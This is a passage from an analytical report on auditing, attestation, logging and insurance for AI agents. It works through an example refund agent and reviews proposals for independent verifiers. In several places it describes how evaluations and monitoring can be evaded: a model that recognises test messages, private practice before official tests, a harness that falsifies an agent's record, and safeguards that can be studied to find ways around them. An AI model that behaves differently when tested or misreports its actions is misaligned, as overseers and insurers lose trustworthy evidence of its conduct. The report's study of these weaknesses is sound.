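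An auditor could apply the idea to Marlpit's refund agent by sending each forbidden request in several forms. Suppose the agent pays out on 1% of short requests in English and 30% of long arguments in Polish. Worst-in-group scoring would give it 30%, and Marlpit's filter for short English messages would no longer help. That score is sensible for a pass mark but too harsh for setting a premium. If only one forbidden request in 20 is a long argument in Polish, and the rest are short and in English, the agent pays out on about 2.5% overall. To predict claims, an insurer needs to know how often each form occurs.

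### What a signed test result proves

Even a well-designed test is of little use to an insurer if somebody can change the result before it arrives. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Attestable Audits* by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

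The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the test to secure hardware, both encrypted, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware calculates a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then runs the test and signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can later use the model inside the same kind of secure environment, which runs the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

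A valid signature is strong evidence that the model got the reported result on the test. Marlpit could not change a failure rate from 6% to 1% in the report, and an audit firm could not write up a test it never ran. DeepDelver accused Delve's auditors of signing prewritten results. A system like this would make that much harder for tests a computer can run, but it would not help with board minutes or staff interviews.

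A valid signature doesn't show that the test was a good one. A test on a thousand easy messages in English would get a valid signature, just as a test on a thousand difficult messages in several languages would. Marlpit could also practise on similar messages on its own computers, then enter the secure environment only when it expected to pass. If every official attempt had to be logged, the public log would show repeated attempts but not the private practice runs.

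A signature can also prove that a safeguard ran without proving that it worked. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that signs a statement each time an AI agent's answer has gone through a particular safety filter. The checks caught every attempt they made to alter the filter's code, the signed statement or the agent's answer. But one of the filters they used missed 46% of the unsafe content in their test. The filter's code also has to be public so that users can verify it, which lets a dishonest developer study it and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the signed statement as proof of safety.

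### Is the tested system the one customers use?

The fingerprint covers only the files that the secure hardware measured. If it measured only the model, Marlpit could later raise its agent's refund limit or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the fingerprint would still match. The hardware would also have to measure the instructions, tools and payment limits to cover the whole agent. Each legitimate update would then need a new test, unless a rule exempted small changes.

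The model tested may differ from the one on sale. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had too little memory for the full version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they tested a compressed version. It answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version on ordinary hardware. The signature correctly links the 51% score to the compressed model, but a customer who uses the full version has to judge how far that score applies to it.

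The customer's own check works only if the model also runs in secure hardware after the sale. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's and Amazon's main services for renting AI models didn't offer secure hardware to customers who reach the models over the internet. If Marlpit rented its model from such a service, it could prove which version of its own software was running, but it would have to trust the service about which model had answered.

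Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The prototype cost $5.80 for every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) the model processed, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, largely because its secure environment could not use graphics chips. Newer hardware lets secure environments use them. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used this hardware to sign statements about large models, adding less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

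Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer of the secure hardware and anyone with physical access to it. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with such access found a way to extract the keys that sign these statements. A signature from a machine in Marlpit's own office is therefore weaker evidence than one from a machine in a large cloud company's data centre.

### What a tamper-evident log can leave out

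Logs are meant to show what an agent did after the test. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If Marlpit deletes a forbidden refund from March, the hash in the next entry no longer matches, and anyone who checks the chain can detect the change. Marlpit could still rebuild the chain from March onwards and sign it again, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent hash to detect this. Checking requires little data even for very long logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a 3-kilobyte proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

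The chain protects only what the agent's software wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Its recorder guarantees that nobody can change an entry unnoticed, but not that every action produces an entry.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example. A firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. It supplies a signed log of three such emails with attachments, and all the signatures and hashes are valid. But the firm's mail server, which keeps its own record, shows four of them from the agent's account, a mismatch that nobody could have found from the log alone. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the agent's account.

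In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on real software. Their key question is who writes the record of an agent's work. Usually it is the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because the false record had not changed since the harness wrote it. They also examined 16 widely available frameworks for running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

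Reading the record more carefully didn't help much. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, the most reliable AI reader caught 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Panels of three people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Checking the harness's record against a second one worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, then used it to find entries that were missing from the harness's record or made up. On a set of runs for which they had fixed all the rules beforehand, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

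The ledger also exposed unintentional gaps in the logs. SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejected some of the model's replies, for instance when a reply asked to use several tools at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in that set. An incomplete log therefore isn't enough to show that a company is hiding something.

An auditor needs much less evidence to disprove a claim about an agent than to confirm it. If Marlpit says that a person approves every refund above £200, one genuine £300 refund with no recorded approval disproves the claim, provided the approval records are complete. Zhao shows that to confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved refund. Marlpit's own log can't provide that, however well Marlpit signs it.

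The second record also has to come from someone with no reason to make it match the first. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the mail server and the approval system, which is a reasonable safeguard against a faulty agent or a careless team. It is weaker when the whole company would gain from a lower premium. Marlpit's insurer would do better to compare the agent's log with the records of the payment company that sent the refunds.

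## Would it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

Taking the choice of auditor away from AI companies would probably make audits stricter, because an auditor could then fail a company without losing it as a client. It would not improve the tests or reveal what a company hides. There is little evidence about which alternative works best, as Brundage and colleagues note. The most relevant result comes from Gujarat, where randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work together cut false reports by about 80%.

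Whether leniency pays depends on what the checker could lose by passing an unsafe system and what it could lose by failing one.

| Arrangement | Possible loss from passing an unsafe system | Possible loss from failing one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires its own auditor | Reputation, if the leniency becomes known | The developer's future business |
| Developer chooses among licensed verifiers | The licence, if the government finds out | The developer's future business |
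| Public body or pooled fund assigns the auditor | Future assignments, if a review finds the mistake | Little or nothing |
| Insurer does the checking | Claims, up to the policy's limit | The customer, if a rival insurer asks for less |

The leading AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with Accenture. Evaluators inside a company can see far more than outsiders who only send messages to a finished model, but the company still picks them. Kalkar and colleagues say tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

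### The case for licensed verifiers

Connecticut is piloting independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private checkers. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, they argue for IVOs, starting from the claim that governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules, while companies have no democratic authority to decide which risks everyone else should accept.

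The government would decide what outcomes it wants on matters such as biological weapons or child safety. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply for licences by showing that their methods are independent and adequate, and would then design and run the tests. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Hadfield and Freedman compare this to American stockbroking, where a private body supervised by a public one regulates thousands of firms.

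Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds a reward for developers who volunteer for certification. A safe harbour would protect certified developers from tort lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball also addresses the worry that developers will choose the most lenient IVO. If the government revoked an IVO's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax IVO, since another client's disaster could lead to revocation and expose it to lawsuits. To limit conflicts of interest, Ball suggests requiring IVO staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from IVO boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an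 industry background.

Supporters disagree about what IVOs would compete on. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts "a race to the top on evaluations". But according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, licensed verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because each would have to achieve the outcomes that the government sets. This second account is more believable, since a developer has an obvious reason to prefer a cheaper or faster check and much less reason to prefer a harder one. But competition on cost and efficiency works only if the government can tell an efficient IVO from a careless one.

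Changing who chooses and pays the auditor could probably help with common mistakes, because a government could compare how many forbidden refunds get past the agents each IVO has certified. The government could not compare IVOs on catastrophes that have never happened.

The threat of losing a licence can be effective even if the government seldom catches anyone. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of £5,000 a year from each of 40 clients and expects to keep them for five years, so its licence is worth £1 million. If it fails Marlpit and Marlpit leaves, it loses £25,000. Passing Marlpit is therefore profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below 2.5%. But if ten of its clients deserve to fail, passing them all saves £250,000, which is profitable if the chance is below 25%. The government would therefore have to be quite good at catching IVOs to deter one from being lenient to everyone.

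Ball calls his penalty "a blunt instrument", and a government might hesitate to use it on an IVO that certifies half the industry. If developers lost protection only for future harm, and not for harm that had already occurred, a developer could stay with a lax IVO until a scandal broke and then move to another with little loss.

### Weil's objection

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that the fear of losing a licence would be too weak a deterrent. An IVO that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find one that does. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis. He also argues that although IVOs are meant to make up for the government's lack of technical expertise, the government would need that same expertise to judge their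 work.

Weil also objects to the safe harbour. A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it by any method worth the cost. Once a certificate protects it from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to do only what earns the certificate. In the earlier example, record work paid Marlpit better than safety work once a point of score was worth more than $20,000. If half the losses that safety work prevented came from lawsuits that a safe harbour would block, that threshold would fall to $10,000.

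IVO supporters do not seem to have replied to Weil directly, but they had discussed some of his points before he made them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) warned that verifiers might work with AI companies "to cheat on government goals". It suggested that rival verifiers might expose the cheating, and that a government could oversee five or ten verifiers more easily than 1,000 AI companies. Overseeing verifiers would take fewer experts, but they would have to be equally skilled. Rivals could expose a lenient audit only if they learned what was in it.

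Fathom had moved some way towards Weil's position a month before his essay. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticised an OpenAI proposal that would let developers hire their own auditors, with no licensing or rules on financial independence. Fathom wants checks for catastrophic risks to be compulsory and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. With only one, developers could not shop around, but the government would find it hard to close.

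Ball and Weil disagree most about lawsuits. Ball points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he thinks AI is a similarly basic technology. He also fears that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards. If he is right, a safe harbour removes an incentive that was already erratic. Weil sees that incentive as the main reason for a developer to spend money protecting strangers. Ball's argument is stronger than Weil's when a developer could have done little about the misuse, but weaker when prevention would have been cheap.

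Both men helped write the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which takes a middle position, though not every author endorses every claim in it. The paper argues that the case for legal protection is strongest where users knowingly misuse a system in a way that even good practice could not have prevented. It warns that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

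The argument over safe harbours matters less where certification brings no legal protection. Kalkar and colleagues report that California enacted SB 813 in September, although Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law lets the state recognise qualified IVOs but does not require any developer to use one.

### Letting the insurer do the checking

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and would give them no immunity. The insurer would be responsible for checking them and could hire the same specialists as an IVO. An insurer that passed an unsafe developer and charged it too little would have to pay the resulting claims. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could afford to pay, but would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

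Weil sees Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing company, as an encouraging example. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks the testing still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safe one. A cyberattack by an AI model, however, could hurt people who never bought anything from its developer.

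UL and Weil's other main example, the insurers' crash-test institute, are better evidence for a plan in which insurers support testing jointly. Groups of insurers supported both organizations, so no single insurer could win customers by skipping the tests. Under Weil's plan, insurers would compete for each developer, and a developer could choose the one that asked the fewest questions. Competition for customers also kept many cyber insurers relying on questionnaires.

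Even honest insurers would face a version of this problem. Suppose Marlpit's agent causes £4,000 of claims in an average year, and five insurers estimate the figure at £2,500, £3,200, £4,000, £4,800 and £5,500. If each charges what it expects to pay, Marlpit will buy from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. That insurer loses £1,500 a year on average. It will soon notice and raise the price if the claims come from frequent wrong refunds, but if they come from one £200,000 accident every 50 years, it could collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake.

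Weil concedes that the problem is worst for extreme catastrophes. He says an insurer would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor, because they are very unlikely and would cost more than the insurer could ever pay. Suppose a developer carries $2 billion of insurance, the minimum Trout proposes for the leading companies, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million. Tests that halved the risk would be worth $100 million a year to society and $1 million to the insurer. If the tests cost $5 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand them.

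Weil proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, while public officials monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also suggests that every frontier developer might have to pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do and members of Trout's proposed mutual insurer would, and that courts could award punitive damages after a near miss.

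These remedies depend on more public expertise than Weil's plan is supposed to need. An insurer bankrupted by a disaster could not pay a penalty for a false assessment, so somebody would have to show before any disaster that the assessment was false. Weil doubts that governments can do this kind of technical work when they supervise IVOs. He expects ordinary precautions, such as better protection against model theft, to reduce extreme risks as well. That seems right for security, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would do little to reduce an insurer's everyday claims.

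Weil does not estimate the premiums. He argues that companies able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford them, and that a developer that can't should change its plans. Hadfield and Freedman warn that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. They also suggest that insurers could charge verified developers less. If the insurer chose the IVO in return for that discount, the developer could shop for a lenient one only by changing insurer.

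### Paying auditors from a common fund

A pooled fund would stop an auditor's income from depending on the goodwill of the company it audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at the time. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, and would assign each company a new one after a set period.

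This would be plenty of money for frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the simplest kind costs $300,000 to $600,000, so one company's $10 million would pay for at least 16 of them. But the companies could presumably stop contributing if the findings embarrassed them. Kalkar and colleagues see this weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

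Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers make the payments compulsory, with fees on a sliding scale. They belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, among other groups, and may benefit from rules that create work for evaluators. One body would license the IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay an IVO for each audit. Each bid would include a plan of the IVO's tests. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough, which should stop a cheap and superficial audit from winning. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement.

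The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. It would pay no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would tempt an IVO to exaggerate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original IVO could block. The administrator could use this reserve for back-checks like those in Gujarat. If the licensing body found that an IVO's conclusions lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the work at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would stop receiving new assignments.

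IVOs also could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. AIUC would break that rule because it helps Marlpit fill the gaps in its policies before testing the agent.

Under this plan, the administrator would mostly choose the IVO, whereas Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random. The administrator could send an education specialist to test an AI tutor, but companies could lobby the administrator, and IVOs may learn which findings it likes. Where several IVOs qualify, Kalkar and colleagues would allow rotation, which leaves less room for favouritism. If a lenient audit led to harm, the administrator would not have to pay for it, so the plan depends heavily on the quality reviews.

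There may also be too few auditors to assign. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues point out that many evaluators share professional and social circles with the developers' staff. Even if a fund pays the fee, an auditor may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues or may hope to work for the developer one day.

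Public employees could also do the audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who does the audits in nine high-risk settings and found that public bodies were heavily involved in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the remaining work to private auditors under public oversight. A jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The study doesn't show which arrangement catches the most problems.

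### Making auditors pay for false reports

Liability for a false report would give an auditor something to lose no matter who hired it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would instead have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under that rule, an IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model would have owed the victims nothing. If a safe harbour also protected the developer, the victims might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap" and say any protection for auditors should avoid it.

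They do think auditors need some protection. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. If auditors fear such a lawsuit more than one from victims, liability could make them more lenient.

Auditors also have few assets compared with the harm they might fail to prevent. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets misses a fault that causes $500 million of damage. The victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from the firm, so making it liable for the full amount would deter it little more than making it liable for $5 million. The firm might also respond by refusing to audit the riskiest systems, which need an audit most. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect auditors from liability only if they had followed established good practice. They also mention a much cheaper measure that has improved financial audits, which is to require the lead auditor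 to sign the findings personally.

### How much could an independent auditor find?

An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still miss a problem because it has too little time or access. The table lists the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Work involved | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
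|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, mainly testing one system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months, with partial access to internals, records and staff | Careless safety work; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
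| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by separate teams, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Tricks that even well-funded experts don't know | Several million dollars a year |

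They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 is much better for detecting gaming because the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, which can expose selective reporting, and checks that customers are getting the model it examined.

The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose its conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires auditors to spread their income across clients. Other professions often hold that no more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees should come from one client. At 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients, which is difficult if it audits only frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for other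 companies.

Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore have enough access to discover that a developer had picked its best results and still have a financial reason not to look closely. It would make sense to apply the payment rule at AAL-2 as well. A common fund could pay for AAL-2 audits long before anyone can carry out an AAL-3 audit, and Brundage and colleagues themselves wanted progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

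None of these payment rules would stop Marlpit from submitting its harmless order-tracking agent and keeping the refund agent out of the audit. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which uses need a check, and would limit each finding to a stated version and use. They would also let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so Marlpit could not pass by withholding its logs. But a strict auditor could still miss Marlpit's filter for test messages, or a model that had learned to recognise tests.

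Cost is a bigger obstacle for Marlpit than for a frontier developer, because even the cheapest frontier audit could cost many times as much as Marlpit's insurance. A common fund would have to accept a much smaller test from a company of this size, perhaps a few hundred new refund requests in several languages. Marlpit would pay a small fee and have no say in who sends the requests.

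## Can prices and access be tied to what happens after deployment?

Insurers and buyers can tie prices and access to what happens after deployment. This probably works better than any pre-deployment test for frequent, visible mistakes, but it works badly for rare disasters. It also changes how companies game the record, because a company that can no longer gain from a flattering test may gain from hiding incidents.

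A rule can set a goal for an outcome without measuring that outcome. Independent verification organisations, for instance, would mostly test products against the government's goals before release. If the goal were that agents pay out on fewer than 1% of forbidden refund requests, Marlpit's filter for short English messages could still help its agent pass the tests. An outcome-anchored measure counts what happened once shops were using the agent. If the shops' payment records show 900 forbidden refunds in a year, the measure counts all 900, even if the agent passed its tests.

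### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works | How a company or auditor could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience-rated premium | Past claims raise or lower the next premium | Settle losses without telling the insurer |
| Discount after a clean period | Insurer returns part of the premium if no incident occurs | Hide or delay the one incident that would cost the discount |
| Deductible | Company pays the first part of every loss | Leave the loss with customers who don't complain |
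| Refundable bond | Company deposits money and gets it back if no harm occurs by a set date | Dispute the cause of any harm |
| Certificate that lapses | A serious incident suspends the certificate until an auditor looks again | Classify the incident as minor |
| Score for auditors | An auditor's access to work depends on how its clients perform later | Turn away risky clients |

Trout lists deductibles and individually priced premiums among insurers' main tools against moral hazard. A deductible works without any record. If Marlpit pays the first £500 of each loss, it bears the whole cost of every £40 wrong refund it must make good, so it has as much reason to prevent them as an uninsured company. But the insurer then doesn't hear about small losses, which might have warned it of larger ones.

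Discounts for a clean period have the same trouble as premium bands. Suppose the insurer returns £5,000 in December if Marlpit has reported no incident all year. After an incident in February, Marlpit has no discount left to lose until January. An incident in late November puts the full £5,000 at risk, so Marlpit has a good reason to pay off the shop quietly. Returning £1,250 each quarter would reduce both problems.

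A bond's advantage is that the money is still there if the company goes bankrupt. But the size of the deposit limits how much the bond can deter, and a start-up can't lock up much cash.

A certificate that lapses after incidents has to account for how much the product is used. An agent with 200,000 conversations a year will have more incidents than an equally safe one with 2,000, so a rule based on a simple count would punish popular products. Marlpit could also lose its contract with the store chain if one mistake led to suspension, and that risk would tempt it to conceal incidents. A quick retest after each incident would be less disruptive and give Marlpit less to fear from reporting.

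### How much should a company's own losses count?

An insurer that uses experience rating has to decide how far to trust a company's own record, since a good year may be luck. Actuaries often use a credibility formula:

premium = Z × own losses + (1 − Z) × class losses, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Class losses are the average for similar companies, and n is the number of years of data. The constant k is large when a company's losses vary a lot by chance and small when companies truly differ from one another.

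Suppose a company has three years of data and losses of $40,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for its class. If k is 6, then Z is 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or one third. Before expenses, the premium is one third of $40,000 plus two thirds of $100,000, or $80,000, so the company's good record saves it $20,000.

If half of the company's losses go unreported, its own losses appear to be $20,000 and its premium falls to about $73,300. The company saves roughly $6,700 a year without preventing any losses.

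Whether a company gains by hiding a loss depends on who would otherwise bear it. A $9,000 loss raises the company's three-year average by $3,000, and a third of that, $1,000, is added to the premium in each of three years, so hiding the loss saves $3,000. That is less than the $9,000 the company would give up if its policy covered the loss. But when the loss is below the deductible, or falls on a customer who never notices, the company gives up no payout and still saves the $3,000. Employers who steered injured workers away from workers' compensation similarly passed the cost to someone else.

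Preventing a fully insured $9,000 loss also saves the company only $3,000. An insurer could strengthen the incentive to prevent losses by giving the company's own record more weight, but this would increase the reward for concealment by the same proportion.

### Scoring car testers by what happens next

California scores the private garages that test car emissions partly by how the cars they certify do on their next test. Most cars more than eight years old need a test every two years. Each garage and inspector gets a follow-up pass rate, which compares those later results with the results of similar cars across the state. The California Code of Regulations adjusts the expected result for mileage, the time since the last certificate and whether the car initially failed its previous inspection, so a garage shouldn't score worse for accepting old cars. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything above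 0.5 is better than expected.

The score affects access to customers. Only garages in the state's STAR programme may test "directed" vehicles, which are mostly older cars and those likely to fail, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Program FAQ*. One way for a garage to meet the programme's follow-up requirement is to have every inspector score at least 0.40, according to the bureau's *STAR Certification*. STAR garages gave directed vehicles about 3.8 million first tests in 2025, a third of all first tests in the state, according to the bureau's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025).

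The bureau also looks for odd patterns in each garage's current tests, such as skipped steps. Its *Best practices for improving STAR scores* says these checks do not identify fraud such as plugging the test computer into a different car. The follow-up rate can reveal such fraud, because a car that should have failed this time will often fail its next test.

Another private garage usually performs the next test, and it may be lenient too. California therefore runs a separate roadside test, to which highway patrol officers direct passing cars. Drivers may refuse it, and the result doesn't affect the car's certificate, so nobody has much reason to cheat. In the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *2024 Smog Check Performance Report* (2024), cars certified by garages with high follow-up scores failed these roadside tests less often than cars from low-scoring garages.

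This is evidence that the score measures quality, though careful owners may also choose better garages. It is harder to tell whether the score made garages stricter. The roadside failure rate fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2023, but the bureau was also pursuing fraudulent garages in court, and its cases based on test data alone led to about 1,200 licence revocations between 2016 and 2023. There is still a lot of bad testing. Among 23-year-old cars, 15% failed at the garage and 31% at the roadside, a gap the bureau blames partly on garages that passed cars improperly and partly on repairs that didn't last.

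A government could score AI auditors the same way, by comparing incidents among the agents they certify with incidents at similar companies. But an AI auditor has far fewer clients than a garage has cars to test, so its score would be less reliable. Suppose 10% of the agents certified by a good auditor have a serious incident each year, compared with 20% for a lax auditor. If each auditor has 40 clients and the government investigates any auditor with eight or more incidents, it will catch the lax one in about 56% of years and wrongly investigate a good one in about 4%. Several years of data would distinguish them better. An auditor could also improve its score by refusing risky clients, unless the government adjusted for risk as California does for old cars.

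### What a clean record can show

If an agent has no incidents in 1,000 independent uses, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 clean uses in a row is 0.997^1,000, or roughly 5%, so an insurer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean uses. For an agent with 200,000 conversations a year, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 600 wrong refunds.

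The uses also have to be independent. A thousand queries from customers asking where their parcel is provide little evidence of how the agent handles someone who argues for a refund.

Real use quickly provides more evidence about ordinary mistakes than a test does. As shown earlier, a test of 1,000 conversations can barely distinguish an agent that makes a wrong refund once in 2,000 conversations from one that does so once in 10,000. In a month of real use, with about 16,700 conversations, the better agent has a 91% chance of making three wrong refunds or fewer, compared with 3% for the worse one.

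The advantage disappears when accidents are rare. An agent that causes a £200,000 accident once in 50 years has a 98% chance of a clean year, and one ten times safer has a 99.8% chance, so a discount for a clean year would go to nearly everybody. Marlpit would need about three million conversations without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that one happens less than once in a million conversations, which would take 15 years. An insurer can't learn anything useful from the worst catastrophes because they come too late, and they can cost far more than it would ever have to pay.

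AI systems also change before claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues warn that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards, and many of its lessons will be out of date by then. Suppose Marlpit changes models every four months and the insurer counts only losses from the current one. In the credibility example, n then falls from three years to a third of a year, which reduces Z from 33% to about 5% and the careful company's saving from $20,000 to roughly $3,200.

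Starting a new record for each model would also be easy to game. After a bad quarter, Marlpit could escape its record by releasing a slightly different version. The insurer would do better to give some weight to the company's whole history, because the same people usually decide how carefully to test each new model.

The cause of even a recent, well-documented loss may be disputed. Suppose Marlpit's agent wrongly promises a customer a £3,000 refund. The fault could lie in the underlying model, Marlpit's instructions, an outdated shop policy or a message a fraudster planted on a web page. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the underlying model alone, then checking the instructions and the documents the agent retrieved. This won't always identify the cause, because the web page may have changed since. Many policies exclude failures that begin with the model provider, which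 gives the insurer a reason to blame the model and Marlpit a reason to blame its own set-up.

### Pricing from what the agent did

An insurer could base its prices on an agent's recorded actions instead of waiting for claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this trace-economic underwriting, where a trace is the log of what an agent did during one task.

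The software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It scores the action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened and how clearly the log would tie any loss to the agent. It multiplies the other scores by the first, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The software combines the average score with those of the riskiest actions, converts the result into a probability of a claim, and uses the customer's assets and the policy terms to calculate the expected payout.

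In one example, an agent repairs software that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check, and score zero. Nearly all the risk comes from running the database update without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is $12,324 because it includes a charge for unusually large losses.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with charging every customer of a product the same price. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, the flat price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700, and the price based on traces differed from it by $569. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task under the flat price.

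The $569 figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation generated each trace from the same hidden failure rate that determined the expected loss, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the risk score was a modest guide to failure. It would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

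Xu and colleagues also tested having the software call for a review before a risky action. On 1,000 real coding runs, this cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% while interrupting 19% of runs. A simpler rule, which stopped every deletion, database change and payment, interrupted 26% of runs and left larger losses. But the losses were hypothetical. The researchers assumed both the dollar amounts, using public incidents as a guide, and how much harm a review would prevent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the rules but can't confirm the amounts.

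Better pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses. A premium moves a loss from one party to another, so this result is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have found a reduction because it used recorded runs, which can't change in response to a price. Real customers might switch off a dangerous tool after seeing how much it added to their premium. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, a simulation by Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), can't show whether they would either, because it holds moral hazard constant.

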